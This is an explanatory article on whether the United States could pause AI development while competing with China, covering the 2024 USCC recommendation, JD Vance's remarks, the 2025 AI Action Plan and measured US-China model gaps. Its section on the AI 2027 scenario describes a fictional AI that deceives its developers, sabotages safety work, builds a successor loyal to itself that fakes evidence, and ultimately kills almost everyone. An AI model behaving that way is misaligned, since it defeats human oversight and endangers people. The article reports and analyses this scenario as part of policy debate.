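# US policymakers on whether America could pause AI while competing with China

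## The 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project" to build general AI

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to training or developing AI systems beyond some level of capability. A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately slowing work at the frontier without stopping it. A pause would be unilateral if the United States stopped with no matching commitment from China. In a coordinated pause, both countries would stop, and each would have some way to check that the other complied. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

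Most proposals for a pause concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at essentially all of them. People who favour a pause mainly fear loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system they built.

The choice between pausing and continuing becomes harder once AI does much of the research on AI, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If automation made research ten times faster, a rival that kept working through a six-month American pause would make progress that once took five years, so the United States would lose far more ground by pausing. People would also have less time to notice that a system was going wrong, so continuing would be more dangerous too. In *Recursive Self-Denial*,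 a Rhodium Group research note of December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat this loop as central to the American debate over technology controls.

Officials who cite China as a reason not to pause AI may mean that America cannot pause, that it should not pause alone, or that no agreement with China is possible. These claims need different evidence. Whether America can pause depends on its own laws and companies. Whether it should pause alone depends on what China would do during the pause. Whether an agreement is possible depends on what China would accept and what each side could verify.

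### The Commission's first recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed the opposite of a pause, asking Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress created the bipartisan commission in October 2000 to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Its twelve members can advise Congress but cannot make policy. All twelve approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations and listed the AGI program first among the ten it marked as most important.

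The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund those contracts. A company that builds a data centre needs years to recover the cost, so a contract that outlasts a single annual budget makes the investment safer. The Commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings the government uses to prioritise its orders with suppliers. A manufacturer with a DX order for chips or electrical equipment has to fill it ahead of commercial orders and most military ones.

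The recommendation includes no budget, and neither measure deals with keeping an AGI under control. The Commission also defined AGI inconsistently. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase fits AGI as most people use the term, while the second describes superintelligence. Congress could not have told from this definition which of the two it was being asked to fund, or when the race would be over.

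The proposal rested on an argument about first-mover advantage. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will "tip the balance of power in its favor". Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the same case to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. He added that "China is racing towards AGI".

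The Commission also called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a group, including batteries, where it saw China clearly ahead, and quantum communications, where China appeared to have an early lead. On AI, it gave the United States the advantage in advanced chips, computing power and models, and called only the contest over data mixed. Estimates it cited put Chinese developers a year or two behind. A country with a lead can pause for a time without losing first place, which a country level with its rival cannot do. The Commission did not consider how much of the American lead a pause of a given length would use up.

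### The evidence that China was racing

The technology chapter describes China's AI ambitions at length. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google, beat China's best player at the board game Go, and two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated that state-led investment in the chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. In October 2023 government departments set a target to raise national computing power by half within two years. Elite universities had opened more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to relate directly to AI, most often to autonomous vehicles.

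None of this is evidence of a race to AGI in particular, because a government that wanted AI only for its factories and army would also build chip plants, train engineers and buy drones. The chapter mentions AGI only in the recommendation itself. It draws on a February 2024 hearing, which Helberg co-chaired, that also leaned towards AI in general rather than AGI. Testimony from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dealt with investment trends and the institutions behind commercial AI development in China.

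Some of the Commission's material suggested that China might not be in an all-out race to build general AI. Chinese regulators make developers test their chatbots on 20,000 to 70,000 questions for "safe" answers, and submit another 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Commission thought that such rules could hold Chinese AI back, and a state in an all-out race might be expected to relax them.

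Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made the central objection on the day the report came out, calling the evidence "threadbare". Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America build it, and asked why, if solid evidence for Helberg's claim existed, the report didn't include it. Lovely read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy, because its 2030 target for the size of China's AI industry was only a little above market forecasts. Lovely was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

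Lovely also listed technical errors that do appear in the Commission's text. The Commission wrote of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors matter less than the gap in the evidence, since someone can get a chatbot's name wrong and still judge a rival correctly, while the urgency of the whole proposal depends on the claim that China is "racing". Lovely argued only that the Commission had not shown China to be in such a race, and did not claim that China was staying out of one.

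The Commission's best evidence may be secret. Its members received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and the military and put some of what they learned into a classified annex, so the lack of evidence in the public report does not prove that they had none. But the briefing topics the Commission named, which ranged from Hong Kong and Taiwan to Chinese overhead surveillance, did not include AI.

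A better reply, which needs no secret evidence, is that China has a record of national crash programmes and would have little reason to announce one for AGI. The Commission cited Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and two large state research programmes begun in 1986 and 1997. If AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first, an America that waits for proof could start too late, so it is safer to assume a race and be wrong. The Commission spelled out similar reasoning about quantum computing a year later. In USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), it wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build quantum computers that can break encryption, and is probably concealing its most advanced work.

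This reply would be sensible if a false alarm only wasted money, but an American crash programme, announced in public and justified by pointing to China, also gives Beijing a reason to begin the race that Washington has assumed. Haste also raises the risk of losing control of a system, whether or not anyone is close behind. And the presumption is hard to correct, because once it includes concealment, a failure to find evidence of a Chinese race no longer counts against it. A smaller step would have been to request an assessment of Chinese work on AGI. The Commission's ten key recommendations did not include such a request, though they did include one for a classified assessment of how well the intelligence agencies could spot Chinese preparations for war, including stockpiles of oil and coal.

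Even if China was racing, that would support only the claim that America should not pause alone. The Commission's own evidence on whether an agreement was possible is mixed. It noted that China had joined the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, supported an American-led UN resolution in March 2024 and met US officials in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks. It considered this engagement "surface-level" because Beijing had shown little willingness to limit military uses. For example, Chinese officials had given no public answer when an American diplomat invited a commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons. The report was current to 11 October 2024. On 16 November, three days before publication, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement had no means of verification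 and fell far short of a coordinated pause, but it showed that Beijing had shifted its position on this point.

### How far the Manhattan Project is a model

The proposal resembles the original Manhattan Project in its funding and urgency. Both rely on federal funds committed before anyone knows whether the project will work, and both need very large industrial facilities. The DX rating also has a close wartime precedent. In September 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, secured the right to use the highest priority rating of the day for scarce materials.

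The Manhattan Project's secrecy is a poor fit for the AI industry. The Washington Times (2024) described the Commission's model as a secret wartime crash project, and the army hid whole towns from the public during the original. AI companies sell their systems to anyone who will pay, and some publish models for others to download and modify. The Commission reported that Chinese companies were building on open American models. The government would have had to close off laboratories and restrict sales to recreate wartime secrecy, and the recommendation proposed neither. The original project also did not stay secret for long. Soviet spies penetrated it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the American one.

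The bomb also had a single customer, the army, which paid for the work, directed it and took delivery of the result. Under the Commission's plan, private companies would do the building and could keep selling to everyone else, with the government as a large and privileged buyer. That would make the programme harder to halt than the Manhattan Project. A president could have ended the wartime project with an order, but under the Commission's plan the government could only cancel its own contracts and would need some other legal power to make the companies stop.

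The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and the proposed AI project is the rival. American leaders began the bomb project because they feared that Germany was building the same weapon. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission examined captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that the German effort was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once the German threat had gone, but the work continued. The belief that China was racing to build the same technology was weaker from the start. As late as 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* described Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress" because of industry constraints and Beijing's own priorities.

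### What became of the recommendation

The proposal could take effect only if Congress passed a law and funded it. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed it with Axios (2025), which saw a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little intention of regulating AI. That November, President Donald Trump borrowed the comparison in an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order likened the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim was scientific discovery, and it did not commit the government to acquiring AGI.

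By then the Commission had dropped the idea from its public list of top recommendations. It sent Congress 28 recommendations on 18 November 2025 and again marked ten as the most important. One of the ten, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and could still include an AGI programme. The other nine neither repeat the proposal nor refer to such a programme as already under way. The Commission now wanted the US to be first in quantum computing, with a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. On AI it focused on holding China back. It asked Congress to require tracking technology on advanced chips and to make chips above a certain power available abroad only as a rented cloud service.

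USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November 2026. Helberg was no longer a commissioner, but Schriver was now chair and Kuiken vice chair. One chapter covered China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, reported 30 recommendations and described several on AI. The Commission wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone in America used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity that America needed. The summary mentions no AGI programme, though a short news item could have omitted one. The measures it describes would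 protect an American lead and restrict China, whereas in 2024 the Commission wanted the government to build AGI first.

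## JD Vance in Paris and Rome: what he said about safety and a pause

On 11 February 2025, three months after the Commission's report, Vice President JD Vance set out the new Trump administration's approach to AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India hosted the summit, which brought together world leaders and technology executives. Britain had held the first summit in the series in 2023 and devoted it to safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead.

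### The Paris speech

According to the full transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance made four main points. The administration wanted American AI to remain the standard worldwide. It thought excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free of ideological bias and would not let American systems become tools of censorship. It also wanted AI to create jobs for American workers.

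Vance's case against regulation was mainly economic. He argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies from newcomers and paralyse a very promising technology. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His best-known line was that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). He also said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*), but he did not say which concerns he would keep.

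Vance also accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. The administration would "block such efforts full stop", he said, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He warned other governments that partnering with such a regime would chain them to an authoritarian master. He did not name China, but his examples of cheap, subsidised technology were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which Chinese companies sell around the world.

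In the speech, Vance did not mention a pause or discuss what would happen if America slowed down and China carried on. The closest he came was his warning about restricting development, which would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration. More than 60 countries signed it, including China (Associated Press, 2025). The signatories promised to widen access to AI and to keep it safe and trustworthy, but they accepted no limits on its development. Declining to sign was therefore not a refusal to pause, and China's signature is not evidence that it would accept a pause.

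### The interview in Rome

Vance did discuss a pause three months later, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him about it in an interview at the US Embassy to the Vatican. Vance was in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV, which had taken place the day before. The Times published the interview on 21 May 2025 as a podcast episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Most of it concerned religion, immigration and tariffs, and AI took up a few minutes near the end.

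Douthat began with the new pope's name. Leo XIV had chosen it in reference to Leo XIII, who developed a Catholic response to industrialisation, and had said the Church now needed a response to AI. Douthat asked Vance how likely he thought an AI-driven economic revolution was during the administration's term, and how much he worried about the harm AI could do.

Vance was calm about jobs. He said new technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. People in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, he said, but there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived. He said truck drivers might get more sleep and spend their working hours on the last miles of a delivery instead of on the highway. Douthat remarked that this assumed slower change than current predictions do, and Vance agreed that it was "a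 relatively slow pace of change".

Vance worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". Young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would form relationships with chatbots built to hold their attention. The company of other people, who have wants and needs of their own, might then seem unsatisfying by comparison. He also thought the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, leaving bank accounts unsafe, and that AI-driven activity in space could cripple communications or turn them against their users.

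Vance then said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. Douthat's previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. The paper was AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he suggested that the arms race might prevent it. Vance said twice that he did not know, according to the Times's edited text as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He explained by asking, if America pauses, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Later accounts often misreport him as saying that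 a unilateral pause is infeasible.

Vance's reply gave a reason to doubt that America should pause alone, but it did not quite answer Douthat's question. He did not mention the government's legal powers or its control over companies. He also did not say that China would refuse to join a pause, or that no agreement was possible.

Vance then said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least on the scale that AI would require. He thought the Church was, and hoped that Pope Leo would provide it. The Church might influence opinion, but it cannot order a company to stop training a model or inspect a Chinese data centre, so this did not answer the question about the pause.

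### The same choice in AI 2027

Vance had recently read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about this decision. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems do almost all of its research, and its algorithms improve about 50 times faster than they would with human researchers alone. Staff then find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them and secretly sabotaging safety work. The safety team wants to take it out of use and go back to an older model. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind, so a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". Vance's reply to Douthat nearly repeats that sentence.

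*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials keeps Agent-4 running with some extra safety training. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. Officials see no further signs of deception, partly because the successor fakes the evidence, and they give it more and more power to beat China. America and China build up AI-designed weapons until their AI systems negotiate a peace that serves only the AIs. In 2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

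In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Outside experts help to prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacement reasons in plain English that people can read, but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. By December DeepCent has caught up. America recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the rival projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. A small committee keeps control of the American superintelligence and happens to use its power fairly well. China's superintelligence is out of its makers' control, and America gives it resources in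 deep space in return for its cooperation.

The lead matters to both endings, but how long a pause a two-month lead allows depends on how fast each company's research is moving. In August 2027 of the scenario, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25 times and DeepCent's 10 times. If both rates had held steady, OpenBrain's last two months of work would equal 50 months at the human pace, and DeepCent would need five months to match it. In the story, DeepCent catches up sooner because OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model while DeepCent has kept going. The slowdown ending turns out well because America has spare computing power as well as a lead. Without the spare computing power, the pause might have led to the outcome that Vance feared.

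In the scenario, China repeatedly seeks a pause, which is nearly the opposite of what Vance feared when he asked whether it would agree to one. Chinese diplomats sound out America about an arms control treaty in August, without success. In the race ending, China is three months behind, and its leader, who is also frightened by the evidence that AI may escape control, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the slowdown ending, China fears America's advantage in computing power and again wants both sides to slow down. This is fiction, not evidence of Beijing's actual policy. But the incentive is plausible, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from freezing a race. If so, China would be most willing to pause when America was ahead, which is also when American leaders would be least willing.

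Any such agreement would need checks. The simplest method in the scenario is for each country to switch off its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be very expensive, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some chips. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the original computing power would allow research at only about 5 per cent of the original speed, so some cheating would be tolerable for a short time, though not for years. A less expensive method would be to build devices into the chips to monitor and report their activity, but someone might tamper with the devices.

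Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and recommended neither ending, although they thought slowing down was the better choice at the point where the story splits. They made their recommendation in 2026. Its centrepiece, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen spoke of spreading the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The team whose scenario Vance had read came to favour a coordinated slowdown, and his objection to America pausing alone does not apply to that proposal.

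### Vance's question as an argument

Vance's question counts against a pause only if China keeps developing AI while America stops, and the pause lasts long enough for China to get ahead. China's lead must also give it power over Americans, and the Chinese government must control the AI that gives it this power.

Vance did not claim to know whether China would keep developing AI during an American pause, and he gave no figure for the length of the pause or the size of the American lead.

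Kokotajlo agrees with Vance about what falling behind could mean. In Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Kokotajlo imagined that both countries had superintelligence but only China used it in its economy and army. After about a year, he thought, China would have complete technological dominance and might be able to shoot down American nuclear missiles. Vance's fear of falling behind is hard to square with what he had said about jobs a few minutes earlier, since an AI that could subdue the United States could presumably also drive a truck. If Vance expects slow change, a pause of some months would do America little harm, but if he thinks a pause could end in enslavement, he has less reason to be calm about jobs. AI may transform hacking and warfare long before it transforms trucking, but Vance did not make that argument.

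Vance's argument is weakest on the question of control. Douthat had asked about AI that seemed to be getting out of control. If American engineers could not control their system, it is not obvious why Chinese engineers, working on similar technology and hurrying to catch up, could control theirs. If they could not, "P.R.C.-mediated" AI would endanger Beijing too. The fault might lie in one American company's methods, and China might have avoided it. Vance's argument depends on some difference of this kind, but he did not identify one.

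An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. America and China can each pause or continue. As long as nobody loses control of an AI, the outcome is worth 90 to America if it continues alone, 70 if both countries pause, 50 if both continue, and 0 if China continues alone. If either country loses control, the outcome is worth −100 to each of them. Each country that continues runs the same separate risk of losing control. If that risk is 20 per cent, continuing alone is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 100 = 52 to America. If both continue, the chance that neither loses control is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the outcome is worth 0.64 × 50 − 0.36 × 100 = −4.

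| Average value to America (invented numbers) | No risk of losing control | 20% risk per country | 40% risk per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| America continues, China pauses | 90 | 52 | 14 |
| America pauses, China continues | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| Both continue | 50 | −4 | −46 |

If there is no risk of losing control of AI, the only danger is Chinese dominance, and America should continue whatever China does. Continuing is worth 90 to America if China pauses, compared with 70 for pausing, and 50 if China continues, compared with 0 for pausing. But America is better off if both countries pause (70) than if both continue (50). If China's payoffs mirror America's, each country will continue out of self-interest, and both will end up worse off than if they had both paused. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma. The usual way out is an agreement that each side can check,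 because each would gain by cheating.

At a risk of 20 per cent, America should pause if China pauses and continue if China continues. In that case, Vance's question is the right one to ask. At 40 per cent, America should pause even if China does not, because an American project would add a second source of disaster to the Chinese one. With these numbers, America does better to join a Chinese pause once the risk passes about 11 per cent, and to pause alone once it passes a third.

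These thresholds depend on the values chosen. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control would score it −100 instead of 0, and then pausing alone would not be better than continuing at any level of risk. Vance's word "enslaved" suggests that he might see it this way. Even then, if China also paused, America would do better to pause once the risk passed about 11 per cent. The example also treats a pause as all or nothing, so it overstates how much a country with a long lead would lose by pausing briefly.

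### Two readings of the answer

Readers of AI 2027 disagreed about what Vance's reply showed. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic writing as SE Gyges argued that if the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it "appears to have failed completely". SE Gyges blamed the plot. Most of it is about the arms race, the Chinese AI is always out of control, and only the American AI can turn out well. This makes keeping AI safe and beating China look like the same goal, so a reader like Vance could easily come away thinking mainly about China. Another participant objected that the story makes the opposite point, that who builds superintelligence first matters less than whether anyone can control it.

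Another commenter called SE Gyges's reading of Vance uncharitable. The commenter argued that American officials had treated China as the main competitor for over a decade and usually responded to any new technology by saying America must win. A vice president treating a pause as conceivable was therefore an "immensely positive outcome" for a single piece of writing. The commenter also thought it was reasonable for Vance to ask what China would do, and took his answer as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. Someone replied that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will always choose beating China.

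Vance could easily have said only that America must win, as he more or less had in Paris. Instead he said that he did not know, so "failed completely" is too strong. But the interview is weak evidence that he shared the main fear behind the scenario, an AI that people cannot stop. The dangers he raised himself were addictive chatbots, hacking and trouble in space, none of which requires such an AI. Douthat brought up AI getting out of control, and Vance answered by talking about China.

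## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and what winning the race means

On 23 July 2025, two months after Vance's interview with Douthat, the White House published the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. Trump had ordered it in his first week in office with Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

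Three officials signed *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025): Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten (2025), grouped under three pillars. The innovation pillar is mostly about removing regulation and getting people to use AI. The infrastructure pillar is about building data centres, chip factories and power plants faster. The diplomacy and security pillar is about selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

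### What counts as winning

The AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan does not define "ecosystem", but it calls for America to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards together. In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable".

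In 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. The Action Plan set no equivalent end point for the AI race. Its aim was to achieve dominance, while the executive order's was to sustain it, and the plan stated that America already led the world in data centres, computing hardware and models. By that description America was winning in July 2025, but there was no point at which it would have won and could safely stop.

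The plan does not mention a pause, AGI or superintelligence. In 2024 the Commission had wanted the government to acquire AGI, whereas the White House wanted American AI of every kind to lead in markets and in war. America could still pursue much of that during a pause at the frontier. Its companies could go on building data centres, selling their existing models abroad and shaping technical standards while training nothing more powerful. The plan even describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bigger obstacle to AI than any shortage of models. But it also says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a long unilateral pause would put that at risk. Such a pause could eventually hurt exports too, if customers switched to better Chinese models.

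### What the plan does about risk

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. They proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. They wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to find out whether frontier models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They wanted federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. They also asked for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which comes close to the assessment missing from the Commission's key recommendations in 2024.

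Most of this was meant to make rapid AI development safer. The Action Plan's main criticism of unpredictable models was that the armed forces and others could not rely on them when lives were at stake, and it presented interpretability research as a way to use AI more fully in national security. The plan set no level of danger at which a company would have to delay a model, and it gave CAISI no power to order a delay.

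A later government could still use some of these measures in a slowdown. Under the plan, CAISI would assess how dangerous the newest American system was and how far behind China was, which a president would want to know before deciding whether to pause. The plan also proposed using location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers. In a coordinated pause, inspectors could use the same checks to find data centres, though the checks would not show what the chips were computing.

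### How far behind China is

CAISI began comparing Chinese and American models soon afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, presented as a response to the Action Plan, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost and security.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) expressed the gap in months. It tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro on nine sets of problems covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each problem as an exam question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ is

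p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the models' scores. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given problem. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a problem that V4 Pro solves half the time.

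DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on the answers. CAISI is part of an administration that wants America to be ahead, but Epoch AI, an independent research group with its own index of model ability, found a similar average gap.

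In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quoted measurements of models' hacking ability from Britain's AI Security Institute. The measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but both open models named, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with American models from the previous December and February.

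| Measurement | Chinese models | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best available at each date | General | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| British institute, quoted by Clark, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |

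The gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months that the British institute measured through most of 2025. After the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people thought the gap had nearly closed. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought Chinese models might be only two or three months behind. An unnamed executive at Anthropic had said six to twelve months that same week.

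K3 did less well in government tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking. K3's general ranking also fell, from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after new American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap shrinks with each strong Chinese release and grows again with the next American one, so an average over several releases is a better guide to its size than any launch-day ranking.

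China's lag of six or seven months roughly limits how long America could pause alone without losing its lead. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would use up nearly all of that lead, while a two-month pause would leave America four or five months ahead. Unreleased models on either side, or AI that speeds up research, could change this estimate.

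China might also slow down during an American pause. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese developers could keep copying the existing ones until they caught up, but they would have to rely more on their own research to get ahead. The Committee offered this finding as a reason to punish the copying, but it is also a reason to think that a unilateral pause would set America back less than China's current lag alone suggests.

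### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that America and China are pursuing different goals, with the leading American companies trying to build AGI and China concentrating on deploying AI across its economy. Chinese policy gives his argument some support. In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a usage rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

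If Chan is right, China could win by the Action Plan's definition without ever having the best model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that Beijing promotes these models to make other countries dependent on them. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the frontier models America is betting on could be losing ground to these cheaper ones. A pause in frontier training would have little effect on who wins a competition over price and adoption.

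The two countries differ less than Chan's argument suggests. The Action Plan is largely about deployment, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said that is the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that Alibaba was working towards superintelligence. China, only six or seven months behind, could also change its goals quickly if America stopped.

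People who worry about falling behind reply that a lead in capability could also decide who wins on deployment. An AI that did most scientific research might design better chips, factories and weapons, or break into a rival's networks before the rival could repair them. Years of installing weaker AI would then give a country little protection. But factories and weapons take time to build, and a lead of a few months may disappear before the leader can turn it into lasting power. Recursive self-improvement could instead make a small lead grow until nobody can catch up. That had not happened by the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's figures still showed Chinese models no more than 14 months behind.

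### Slowing China instead of pausing

The United States tries to slow China's AI development rather than its own, mainly through export controls, which restrict Chinese users from buying or accessing advanced chips. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models. Export controls fit the goal of winning the race better than a pause does, because they need no agreement with Beijing and let American labs continue at full speed. On their own, they do not reduce the risk that an American company loses control of its AI system.

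The Action Plan described denying adversaries computing power as a matter of national security. Besides location checks, it proposed using intelligence officers to help trace smuggled chips and placing new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It called for allies to adopt American controls, with tariffs as one possible punishment for those that supplied China instead. It did not specify which chips China should be unable to buy.

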